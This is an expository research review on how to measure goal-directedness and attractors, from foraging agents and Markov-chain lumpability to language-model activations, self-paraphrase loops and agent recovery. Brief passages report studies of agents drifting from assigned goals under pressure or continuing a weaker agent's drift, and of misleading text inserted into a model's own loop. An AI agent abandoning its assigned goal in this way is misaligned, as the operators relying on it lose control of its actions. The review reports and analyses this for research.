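A perfect sensor would provide infinitely many bits, because direction is continuous. If the forager needs only 3.6 bits, its semantic efficiency is therefore zero. Recording directions to the nearest degree limits a perfect sensor to 8.5 bits and gives an efficiency of 0.43. Recording them to the nearest sixtieth of a degree gives 14.4 bits and an efficiency of 0.25. The threshold of 3.6 bits doesn't depend on the recording precision in this way.

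But the threshold isn't quite semantic information as Kolchinsky and Wolpert defined it. They require viability to stay exactly the same, and any error in the heading makes the forager travel slightly farther. By their definition, then, every bit matters and the amount of semantic information is infinite. To get a finite amount, the observer has to choose how much loss of lifetime is acceptable. By the formula that Sowinski and colleagues give for the extra distance, 3.6 bits keep the loss within about 4%, about 4.5 bits keep it within 1%, and about 6.1 bits keep it within 0.1%.

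In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) build such a tolerance into the definition. They simulate a bacterium searching for nutrients on a 10-by-10 grid and accept a loss of up to 10% in its survival rate after 200 steps. The bacterium can normally sense up to nine nutrients at a time, but a limit of three keeps the loss within the tolerance when nutrients are scarcest, and a limit of four does so when there are more. The richer environment requires a better sensor because a weak one saturates there and can't detect whether the concentration is rising.

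Both groups had to simplify the description before computing anything. Sowinski and colleagues kept only the forager's heading, whether it had a target, and the nearest item of food, because they thought the full set of states might be intractable. Brand and colleagues replaced each arrangement of nutrients with a mixture of single-nutrient states, because estimating probabilities for every arrangement was infeasible. They also compared a dozen interventions, such as limits on the sensor, rather than every coarse-graining of the environment. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which simulates a planet whose plants influence its climate, finds a similar plateau in viability but doesn't claim a strict threshold, because it lacks a full set of scrambled runs.

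These studies also disagree about where viability comes from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hoped that one could eventually derive it from the system's attractors. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kolchinsky co-wrote, calls viability an emergent property of the dynamics rather than something imposed from outside. The earlier account fits the applications better, since researchers have variously used average lifetime, survival rate and the share of a planet's habitable area that plants cover. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) considers the energy an agent can extract from its environment, or the work it saves in returning to a desired distribution of states. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues,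 2025) treats a cancer cell as the system and bases its viability on how strongly it responds to a drug, a measure that reflects the doctor's goal rather than the cell's.

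## Language models described by activations, text or task state

The designers of the food-seeking agent defined its state variables, whereas a language model's state can be described with several different sets of variables. The model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A surrounding program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the program also carries out commands that the model writes, such as editing a file, people call the whole system an agent.

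One can track a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while producing the next token. One can also track the text from turn to turn, or only the state of the task, such as the contents of the files an agent is editing.

| | Activations | Text | Task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | One layer | One reply | One action |
| Attractor | A region that activations move towards from many starting values | A text, a cycle of texts or a group of similar texts | The finished task, or a state in which the agent gets stuck |
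| Disturbance | Overwriting some activations | Editing the text or inserting more | Undoing work or making a command fail |
| Recovery | Return to the values of an undisturbed run | Return to the earlier text or group | Repairing the damage and going on |
| Environment | The prompt and the other tokens | The instructions and the random choice of tokens | Tools and other programs, and the model too if only the files count as the system |

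Activations fit the earlier definitions least well. A forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B ends after 32 layers, and each layer applies a different rule. Activations can move towards a region during the pass, but nobody can check whether they would stay there.

### Activations

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer updates the list by adding its output to those numbers. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) reduced the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B's stream to two, which give its position along the two directions in which it varies most. They gave the model the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," moved the stream to various points in this two-dimensional space, and let the remaining layers run.

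When the stream was moved at layer 7, 15 or 23, it came back fairly close to its undisturbed path. Moves at layer 0 often left it far away, and moves at layer 31 disrupted it even more. The layer 31 result means little, because numbering starts at 0 and layer 31 is the last layer, so no later layer could correct the move. The abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but in this experiment the stream recovered best from moves at the middle layers.

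The picture leaves out 4,094 directions, and each move resets all of them to their average values. Each move therefore disturbs the stream much more than the picture shows, and a stream that returns to its original position in the picture may still differ from its earlier state in ways that change the next token.

Other studies keep all the directions and use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two streams point the same way, whatever their lengths. This measure can show a recovery from a disturbance even when the distance between the streams stays the same. Suppose a stream has length 1 and a disturbance pushes it sideways by 1. Its cosine similarity to the undisturbed stream is 0.71. If later layers add 9 units in the original direction to both streams, the similarity rises to 0.995, though the streams are still 1 unit apart. This could well matter in practice, since Fernando and Guitchounts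 found that activations grow from layer to layer.

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the cosine similarity also returned towards 1 after researchers injected a vector into the stream. They also measured how much of the disturbance remained along the injected direction, and this decayed exponentially. Dilution can't explain this decay if it is in absolute size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a design that rotates the stream at layer 2 without changing its length, then measures the effect at the second-to-last layer. It builds on earlier findings that small disturbances to typical activations have little effect later in the model.

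The choice of boundary also matters. If an experimenter disturbs only the last token's activations, later layers still read the undisturbed activations of the other tokens in the prompt, and some of the correction may come from those. With the boundary around the last token, that part of the correction comes from the environment, as it does for a satellite whose thrusters are outside the boundary.

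The choice of target also matters. Fernando and Guitchounts looked for a return to the path of one particular prompt. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) instead proposes that prompts about the same concept collapse into a shared region at certain layers. If that region is the target, a disturbance that replaces one sentence about a concept with another would count as harmless, even though the original path is lost.

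### Text

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. They measured the difference d between two texts by edit distance, roughly the share of characters one has to change to turn one into the other. If Tᵢ is the text after i rounds, their score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂).

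For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high τ alone does not show a cycle. Each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it, which is better evidence of a cycle.

In their example, a sentence about the filibuster alternates between "safeguard" and "protection", and between "dominating" and "overpowering". Recording the wording shows a cycle of two states, but recording the meaning shows hardly any movement, just as recording x² hides the difference between x and −x.

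Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, recorded meaning rather than wording, using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. He asked an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to make one sentence about music slightly more fluent, 50 times over. The sentence settled without oscillating, but the number of attractors depended on the radius used to group similar sentences. He found five attractors with a radius of 0.1, two with 0.2 and one with 0.3. Wang and colleagues used different models and instructions, so the choice to record wording or meaning may not be the only reason the two studies reached different conclusions.

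When Tacheny told the same model to summarize the sentence and negate its main idea, he found no groups at any radius. He concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls the behaviour, but one model and one starting sentence are weak evidence for this. Wang and colleagues alternated among four models and, separately, among four paraphrasing prompts, and the cycle persisted in both cases. They also found cycles when translating back and forth between two languages, but there the instructions impose an alternation.

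To disturb the paraphrasing, Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Some of the drop may come directly from the edits, because two otherwise identical texts with separate 5% edits can differ by about 10%. Since the edits never stopped, the experiment tests how well the cycle holds up under constant disturbance, not whether it returns after a disturbance ends.

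In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps and, at a single step, inserted a passage written to look like a natural continuation but lead elsewhere. He sorted the texts into groups by meaning and compared each disturbed run with a matching undisturbed run. This comparison is essential because two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time.

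The table shows his results for a 400-token insertion, about 300 words.

| Memory | What counts as a lasting effect | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | Ends in a different group from its twin | 67% |
| Last 12,000 characters | Leaves its original group and is outside it at the end | 36% |
| Last 12,000 characters | Ends in the group it jumped to, judged by the last 4,000 characters | 16% |
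| Last 12,000 characters | The same, judged by the last reply alone | 27% |
| Everything | Leaves its original group and is outside it at the end | About 50% |

The first four rows differ only in how they describe the system. The last row changes the system itself, because a model that still has the insertion in its context keeps responding to it. The result also depends on the time limit. With full memory and 2,000 inserted tokens, after the usual 30 steps 32% of runs were in the group they had jumped to, and after another 50 steps 46% were.

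If the state is the whole transcript, a loop that only adds text can never recover from a disturbance, because a growing transcript never returns to an earlier state. Recovery becomes possible when the observer looks only at recent text, or when the program deletes old text, including the disturbance. Kaplanski also tested loops in which each reply replaces the previous text. In these loops the inserted passage became the new state, so nearly every run ended in a different group and the loops seemed extremely fragile. When he showed the model the passage without storing it, between 12% and 32% of runs ended in a different group.

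The target can be something other than a text, such as a steady level of departure from instructions. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracks how far a model departs from its instructions over a conversation and finds that the departure levels off instead of growing without limit. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered that level. By a dynamical measure the conversation converges, even though the model remains some distance from what the user asked for.

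### Task state

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) disturbs a model's text and measures recovery by success on the task. A model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem, a second model inserts an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continues. The recovery score is the first model's success rate with the error as a percentage of its success rate without it. Only the final answer counts, so the model can recover even if its wording never returns to what it would have been.

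Most agent studies count recovery this way. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents' recovery from their own errors. In OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%). On web tasks they recovered from 66 of 201 (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps, but some took as many as 78, so a shorter time limit would lower the recovery rate. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, the rates ranged from 43.8% for Claude 3.7 to 64.4% for the later Sonnet 4.5.

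Sometimes the program surrounding the model determines the result. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), hardware faults corrupted a model's output. Agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed commands, either by noticing that nothing had changed or by checking the command against the tool's specification. They never recovered from "token storms", outputs that contain no valid action, because the test program ends the run when it receives one. The test therefore doesn't measure what the model would have done with another turn.

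Agents can rank differently depending on which runs or tasks form the denominator of the score. *When Tools Fail* (2026) counts only the runs that meet a planted failure, so an agent gets no credit for happening to avoid a broken tool. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) takes the tasks that a model completes without disturbance and measures the share it still completes under disturbance. By this measure, a small Qwen model did better under interruptions than the leading models, although it completed fewer tasks overall than GPT. Gemini kept a larger share of its successes when actions failed at random than when interruptions occurred.

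A coarse record can even hide whether an agent usually succeeds or usually fails. Some tests let an agent try several recovery actions from the same point and record only which action did best. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this record cannot distinguish two actions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 from two with rates of 0.2 and 0.1. With one independent attempt at each action, both pairs give a 0.18 probability that only the first action succeeds, a 0.08 probability that only the second does, and a 0.74 probability of a tie.

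| Success rates | Only the first succeeds | Only the second succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The record merges the last two columns into "tie", which has probability 0.74 in both cases.

Task state can also leave out information that determines the next action. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found that every agent they tested drifted further from its assigned goal in long tasks with pressure to abandon it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer agents, told to maximize a hedge fund's profits in a simulation, mostly resist such pressure. But when they take over a transcript in which a weaker agent has already drifted, they often continue the drift. Two agents with the same instructions and portfolio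 may therefore trade differently because they have read different histories. An observer who records only the portfolio could not tell why the system recovers in some runs but not in others.

### Where the goal is stored

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, tries to separate real goals from apparent ones. It proposes using interventions to test for mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information", in systems ranging from simple dynamical systems to language models and robots. This is more ambitious than the position of Rajcic and Søgaard, who hold that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

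To test whether a system stores a goal, one changes the suspected store and checks whether the behaviour switches to the new goal. To test whether the system stabilizes the goal, one damages the store or blocks the behaviour, then stops interfering and checks whether the system ends up pursuing the old goal. Both tests require specifying a variable that holds the goal, the outcomes that count as pursuing it, and a system boundary that includes the store. The stabilization test also requires a range of disturbances and a time limit.

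In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) ran a storage test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They gave the model a list of small programming tasks and let it reach the start of the next task. They then made 250 of its attention heads, the components that read earlier tokens, read a list from another prompt instead. In about 94% of cases the model wrote code for the other prompt's next task, even in a different programming language. The same swap with 250 other randomly chosen heads worked once in 512 attempts.

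The goal is stored in the model's record of the prompt, and the model seems to read it repeatedly. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model has almost no alternative, because passing information from one token to a later one uses up a layer, and the goal is readable only from about layer 40 of 64. A goal passed from token to token would run out of layers after 24 tokens, but the goal often lasts for more than 30.

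Whether the system stores its own goal depends on whether it includes the prompt. If the prompt is counted as part of the environment, the model only reads a goal stored outside it. Sen Sharma and colleagues make a related point about theories of intention, some of which require a single lasting representation while others allow a person to retrieve a goal when needed.

Their swap stays in place while the model writes, so it tests storage rather than stabilization. As for stabilization, they report that models of this size do not reliably keep to a goal when they encounter planted obstacles.

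### One run, several descriptions

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closest to scoring one model under two descriptions. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid world with walls. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid from its activations. They could then check whether each move was the best one on the real grid and whether it was the best one on the reconstructed map.

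| Grid | Best move on the real grid | Best move on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the decoder labels only about 70% of squares correctly, so some errors on the map may come from the decoder. When the researchers counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the map explained more moves than the real grid did. However, this looser standard would raise the score for any map.

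This experiment scores single moves, not convergence or recovery. No published study seems to have applied a dynamical score to the same runs under activations, text and task state. The verdicts could differ between the three descriptions. Suppose an agent replies at every turn with the command "add 1 to the number in the file" and never looks at the file. The latest reply is at a fixed point from the start, but the number keeps increasing. Conversely, an agent that has finished sorting a list may report its success in new words at every turn while the list stays the same. Activations are more closely tied to text than task state is, because a model that gets exactly the same input computes the same activations.

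The existing experiments each disturb one kind of state and look for recovery in one kind.

| Disturbance in | Recovery or effect in activations | In text | In task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Fernando and Guitchounts | Sen Sharma and colleagues | *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* |
| Text | | Kaplanski | *Inherited Goal Drift* |
| Task state | | | *When Tools Fail* |

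*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which compares the activations from a corrupted text with those from the clean text at each layer, belongs in the first empty cell. But the studies use different models and tasks, so the entries in a row don't show how a single disturbance looks under each description.

Researchers could fill the whole table with one experiment on a single agent. The agent should run on a model with public weights, so that researchers can read and change its activations, and it should work on a set of files with automatic tests. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that saves an agent's text and working environment together and restores both. Researchers could start hundreds of runs from one saved point. They would rotate the activations at one layer during one reply in some runs, insert 400 tokens of unrelated text or undo a finished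 edit in others, and leave the rest unchanged. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison from a shared starting point to distinguish recovery attempts that help from those that do harm.

The researchers would record activations, replies and files in every run, and use the undisturbed runs to measure how much each varies by chance. They would have to fix the distance measures and the time limit beforehand, and should score the replies by both wording and meaning. If the agent notices the undone edit and repairs it, the files and the full transcript will give different results, because the files return to their earlier state but the transcript can't, since it now contains the repair.

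## Choosing variables that predict themselves

When an agent adds 1 to the number in a file at every turn, the next number depends only on the present one. The number therefore has predictive closure, which means that its present value predicts its future as well as the computer's full microstate does.

Several researchers have proposed that closed variables, whose current values predict their own future values, are the right ones for describing a system. If they are, a measure of goal-directedness could start from a list of these variables instead of an observer's preferences.

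### Exact closure

For a Markov chain, the test is lumpability, which "edge or middle" passed and "left or right" failed in the example of the wandering token. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced the condition in 1963, according to *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025). For any two groups A and B, and any two microstates i and k in A, it requires that

Σ P(i → j) = Σ P(k → j), with both sums taken over all j in B.

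*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the groups form a Markov chain from every starting distribution if and only if the grouping is lumpable.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use a chain with these transition probabilities:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
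| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4} is not lumpable, because the total probability of moving into the first group is 1 from state 1 but 0 from state 2. The grouping {1, 3}, {2, 4} is lumpable, because the total probability of moving into either group is 0.5 from every state.

The four states behave exactly like a record of the last two flips of a fair coin, with the older flip first (HH, HT, TH, TT). At each step the newer flip becomes the older one and a fresh flip takes its place. The first grouping shows only the older flip, and the second shows only the newer one. Each looks like a series of fair coin flips on its own. But anyone who knows the microstate can predict the first grouping's next value perfectly, because it is the present newer flip. The microstate doesn't help predict the second grouping's next value, which is a fresh flip. So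 watching a variable by itself can't show whether it is closed.

### Measuring the leak

Lumpability is all or nothing. Information theory can measure how far a grouping falls short. If X is the microstate, Z its group and Z′ the next group, the shortfall is

leak = I(Z′; X | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | X).

Leakage is the number of bits that the hidden details add to a prediction of the group. It is 1 bit when the older flip defines the group and 0 when the newer one does. For the token that wanders over four positions, leakage is 0.31 bits when the groups are "left or right" and 0 when they are "edge or middle".

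Rosas and colleagues also give an example in which the gap is partial. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. From state 1 the system always stays in A, from state 2 it leaves half the time, and from either state in B it moves to A a quarter of the time. An observer who knows the present and previous groups has 0.733 bits of uncertainty about the next group, and an observer who knows the present microstate has 0.552 bits. By the same calculation, an observer who knows only the present group has 0.738 bits, so adding the previous group reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.005 bits, compared with 0.186 bits for knowing the microstate.

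In other cases, memory removes the leak entirely. Suppose a system cycles through four states, and a record shows A for the first two and B for the last two. The record reads AABBAABB, so either letter can follow A. The leak is 1 bit given only the present letter, but two successive letters determine the next. Bertschinger and colleagues introduced a condition called information closure in 2006, and later versions allow prediction from a variable's whole past. The AABB record is closed under those later versions, though it is not lumpable.

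*Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) counts a macroscopic variable as self-predicting if the transfer entropy to it from the microscopic process is zero. For example, the average position and total momentum of a galaxy's stars predict themselves perfectly, without any information about individual stars. Most coarse-grainings fail this test. Barnett and Seth search for those that pass by minimizing the transfer entropy over possible coarse-grainings, as *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already suggested. They also show that recording x³ instead of x doesn't change the result, and that if one variable passes the test, any coarse-graining of it that passes relative to that variable also passes relative to the microscopic process.

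They warn, however, that a closed variable need not predict itself well. The variable "edge or middle" is closed, but its present value gives 0 bits of information about its next value, whereas "left or right" gives 0.19 bits even though it is not closed.

### From observations to macrostates

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore start from the variables that an observer can measure and wants to predict. If these variables don't predict themselves, the observer has to add distinctions until they do. Shalizi and Moore argue that good macrostates are the groupings that result, and that there is a unique coarsest such grouping for any initial choice of variables.

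To predict whether the token will be in the left or right half, an observer has to distinguish position 1 from position 2, because only position 2 borders the right half. The observer has to distinguish positions 3 and 4 for the same reason, and so ends up tracking all four positions. An observer who wants to predict whether the token will be at an edge or in the middle needs just those two categories. Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", although any question about a system has a definite answer.

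Their method comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and use information about their past. The theory puts two histories in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The record AABBAABB has two letters but four causal states, one for each pair of letters that can come last. These match the four hidden microstates, so the observer has reconstructed the microstates from the record.

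Counting causal states instead of microstates also helps with the dummy bits that inflated the basin score. Two microstates that differ only in bits about to be cleared have the same future, so they belong to the same causal state. Under this count, the rule that halves the numbers 0 to 7 scores 2 bits rather than 3, because 0 and 1 have the same future, as do 2 and 3, and so on. Adding n dummy bits that reset at every step leaves the score at 2. But if each dummy bit first moves to a second cell and is cleared one step later, its value appears once in the future, and the score rises by n as before.

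### Levels that behave like software

Rosas and colleagues extend the idea from prediction to intervention. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. To find such levels in natural systems, they compare two sets of causal states for a macroscopic variable, one based only on the variable's own history and the other on the full microscopic history. If the two sets match, they call the variable causally closed, because its own history captures every difference that matters to its future.

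Causal closure and information closure are provably equivalent. The equivalence supports claims about interventions only if the microscopic description is complete. If that description leaves something out, closure shows only that the recorded microscopic details don't improve the prediction.

One of their examples is a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. The rule treats all the molecules alike, so if z molecules are on the left, the chance that one leaves is qz/n, whichever molecules they are. The number on the left is therefore lumpable. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) studies how closed levels and symmetries are related in general, and *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) uses the symmetries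 of a graph to find lumpable groupings.

Another example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off and the connections store several patterns. When the network starts near a stored pattern, it tends to settle into it. Rosas and colleagues describe the network by its similarity to each stored pattern. They show that these similarities determine the probabilities for every neuron's next state. The similarities therefore form a closed variable, one that predicts itself, and the stored patterns are its attractors.

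### The case for closed variables

If a closed variable has an attractor, the variable reaches it from a given value regardless of the underlying details. An experimenter testing recovery can therefore set the variable to that value in any convenient way. If the variable isn't closed, two disturbances that set it to the same value may have different results, so the measured recovery rate depends partly on how the experimenter produced them.

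Closure also resolves some of the earlier puzzles. In Gershenson and Heylighen's four-state system, the change in entropy depended on how the states were paired. Under the rule used earlier to connect the two sets of probabilities, a1 moves to a b state with probability 1/3 and a2 does so with probability 2/3, so pairing the states by letter isn't lumpable. Pairing them by number isn't either. Pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1 is lumpable, because every move stays inside a pair. Requiring closure therefore leaves only the pairing that shows neither organization nor disorganization.

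It also rules out the swap that imitated Maxwell's demon, since the system's next bit depends on the memory bit. The information version is less strict than lumpability here, because the leak depends on the starting distribution. The leak at the first step is 1 bit if the memory is random, but 0 if the memory always starts at 0, because the microstate then adds no information about the system's next bit.

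Exact closure removes false goals from a finite reversible system, but it does so by removing all convergence. Such a system has no attractors at the finest level, and a lumpable grouping of it has none either. In a lumpable grouping, all the members of a group move to the same next group. Since every group has a predecessor and the number of groups is finite, no two groups can move to the same one. The rule for the groups is therefore reversible as well. To find a goal in such a system, one has to accept some leakage or restrict the starting states.

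The two-chamber gas avoids this problem because its microscopic rule is random. With 40 molecules, the number on the left can take 41 values. If all 41 start out equally likely, its entropy falls from 5.36 bits to 3.71 in the long run (for q between 0 and 1), as the gas spreads out roughly evenly. If someone moves ten molecules to the left, the number drifts back. Closure makes a score more reliable, but it doesn't make the score a measure of goals. This variable is perfectly closed, and it converges and recovers, but few people would say that the gas is trying to spread.

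### One bit that resets and one that flips

A very simple system can have closed variables with different dynamics. Suppose it consists of two bits, one that resets to 0 at every step and one that flips at every step. Neither affects the other, so each predicts itself perfectly. The first has an attractor at 0, which it reaches from any start, while the second alternates forever between 0 and 1.

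There are 15 ways to group the four microstates, and 9 of them are closed. The table shows 5 of the 9, with all four microstates equally likely at the start.

| Closed description | Entropy at the start | Entropy after one step | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipping bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resetting bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Resetting bit, and the flipping bit only while the first is 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

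The last description has three states. It leaves out the flipping bit once the other bit has reset, so it shows more convergence than the full description.

Closure was proposed as a way to choose the description, but here it leaves nine candidates with scores from 0 to 1.5 bits. A defender of closure could reply that the system has two parts, one that settles and one that doesn't. This is a good reply to the second and third rows, since each row accurately describes some variable. Observers who agree to watch the resetting bit will agree on its score, but closure doesn't determine whether they should watch that bit or another variable.

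The single-state description is a problem in every system because it is always closed. Predicting that the system will be in its only state requires no further detail. Gershenson and Heylighen suggest choosing the level at which the next state is easiest to predict, which would also select this description. *Coalescence in Markov chains* calls two groupings trivial, the one that puts all microstates into a single state and the one that keeps every microstate separate, and counts a chain as lumpable only if it has some other lumpable grouping.

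### Requiring information

An obvious fix is to require that a closed variable also carry some information about its future. The single state carries 0 bits and fails this test, while the flipping bit carries 1 bit and passes. The resetting bit also fails, with 0 bits, because its next value is 0 whatever its present value is. Effective information, which sets every state equally often, gives the same results. The requirement therefore excludes the resetting bit, which has an attractor, and keeps the flipping bit, which has none.

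Slower convergence carries some information, but only temporarily. If the bit resets with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise keeps its value, a random start gives 0.31 bits of information at the first step, and this amount shrinks towards 0 as the bit settles.

Rosas and colleagues' way of separating trivial levels from nontrivial ones has the same effect. They consider two rules for a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. Under the first, each cell's new value is 1 if it differs from its neighbour and 0 otherwise, so the number of 1s is always even after one step. The second rule preserves the number's parity, that is, whether it is even or odd. Parity is closed under both rules. They class it as trivial under the first, because it is always even, and as nontrivial under the second, where it stores 1 bit. Yet only the first rule makes odd and even starting states converge to the same parity.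 Their theory assumes that a system's statistics don't change over time, so it describes the ring only after this convergence. They leave systems with changing statistics to future work.

Shalizi and Moore use a ratio instead of a fixed amount. Their measure, predictive efficiency, is the information a variable's past gives about its future divided by the entropy of its causal states. The internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon has an entropy of 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 bits help predict its value a millisecond later, so its efficiency is 0.87. They estimate an efficiency of 0.5 for the microstate over a nanosecond, but note that it would be almost zero over a millisecond.

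*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare descriptions. The ratio is a sensible way to choose between describing a gas by its energy and describing it by the positions of its molecules. For goals, it works no better than the fixed amount, because the flipping bit has an efficiency of 1, while the resetting bit's efficiency, once it has settled, is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

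### Allowing a tolerance

Few real variables predict themselves perfectly, so researchers look for ones that come close. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) measures how far a grouping is from meeting the lumpability condition, then chooses the transition rates for the groups that minimize this discrepancy.

Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*, searched for nearly closed variables in a simulated five-node brain network by minimizing the transfer entropy from the nodes to combinations of them. When they varied the connection strength and the amount of noise, the remaining transfer entropy was largest when the two were in balance and smaller when either dominated. The searches often stopped at local optima, so better variables may exist. *Emergent multiscale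 organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* applies the same kind of search to recorded brain activity.

Researchers have to decide how small a leak must be for a variable to count as closed. Milinkovic and colleagues suggest accepting a variable if a statistical test can't distinguish its leak from zero. This rule is reasonable for data analysis, but it makes closure depend on the length of the recording. With a standard test on two-valued variables, a leak of 0.001 bits per step would usually go undetected in a thousand steps but would almost certainly be detected in a hundred thousand, so a longer recording could disqualify the same variable.

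Exact closure rules out convergence in reversible systems, but allowing a tolerance brings it back. A tolerance doesn't help with the two bits, because their leaks are already zero.

### Preferring finer variables

One could also choose the closed variable that keeps the most detail. This rule excludes a variable with only one state, but it always selects the full microstate, which has no attractors in a finite reversible system.

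Excluding the microstate as well doesn't give a unique answer, because the two-bit system has three closed descriptions with three states each, and none of them is finer than another. One is in the last row of the table, and its entropy falls by 1.5 bits. The other two each merge a pair of microstates that differ only in the resetting bit, and the entropy of each falls by 0.5 bits.

The grouping is unique if someone first specifies what to predict. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) derives the grouping from a prediction task, which specifies an observable, a time horizon and the sequence of conditions that the system will meet. A different sequence of conditions may require a different grouping. The dynamics then determines which distinctions matter, as in Shalizi and Moore's method. But the resulting description has an attractor if the observer chooses to predict the resetting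 bit and none if they choose the flipping bit, so for a measure of goal-directedness, choosing what to predict comes close to choosing the goal.

### Can an open system be closed?

If a torpedo is chasing a ship that turns unpredictably, the torpedo's course can't be predicted from its own past. Requiring complete closure would therefore exclude one of the clearest cases of goal-directed behaviour.

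Barnett and Seth deal with this by treating the environment as known. If Y is the macroscopic variable, X the system's microstate and E the environment, they require that

I(Y′; X | Y, E) = 0,

where X, Y and E include their pasts. The torpedo's course passes if the molecules in its rudder add nothing once one knows the course so far and where the ship has been. This separates independence from internal details, which a goal-directed system can have, from independence of the outside world, which it usually can't. But Barnett and Seth take the boundary between system and environment as given, so their method can't say where the torpedo ends.

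Bertschinger and colleagues had a more ambitious idea in 2006. They suggested that a system might reduce the flow of information from its environment by modelling it. A rock in a vault receives no information either, so they distinguished trivial from nontrivial closure. In its one-step form, their measure is

I(S′; E) − T(E → S),

which is high when the environment is informative about the system's next state but the system's own past already supplies that information. For the bit that copies a clock, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the toggle driven by coin flips, it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. It always equals the plain autonomy score minus the conditioned one, so it depends on the boundary in the same way as they do.

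*Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) tests the measure on a system that learns. The learner observes a series of independent random events and counts how often each outcome occurs, which is all it needs to estimate their probabilities. If the events are flips of a fair coin, every flip changes the count unpredictably, so the transfer entropy stays at 1 bit per step. The learner therefore never becomes informationally closed, even as it becomes an excellent model of the coin. Its score still rises because the measure's other term, the entropy of the count, grows without limit. By the paper's formula, the measure is about 3.4 bits after 100 flips and 6.7 bits after 10,000.

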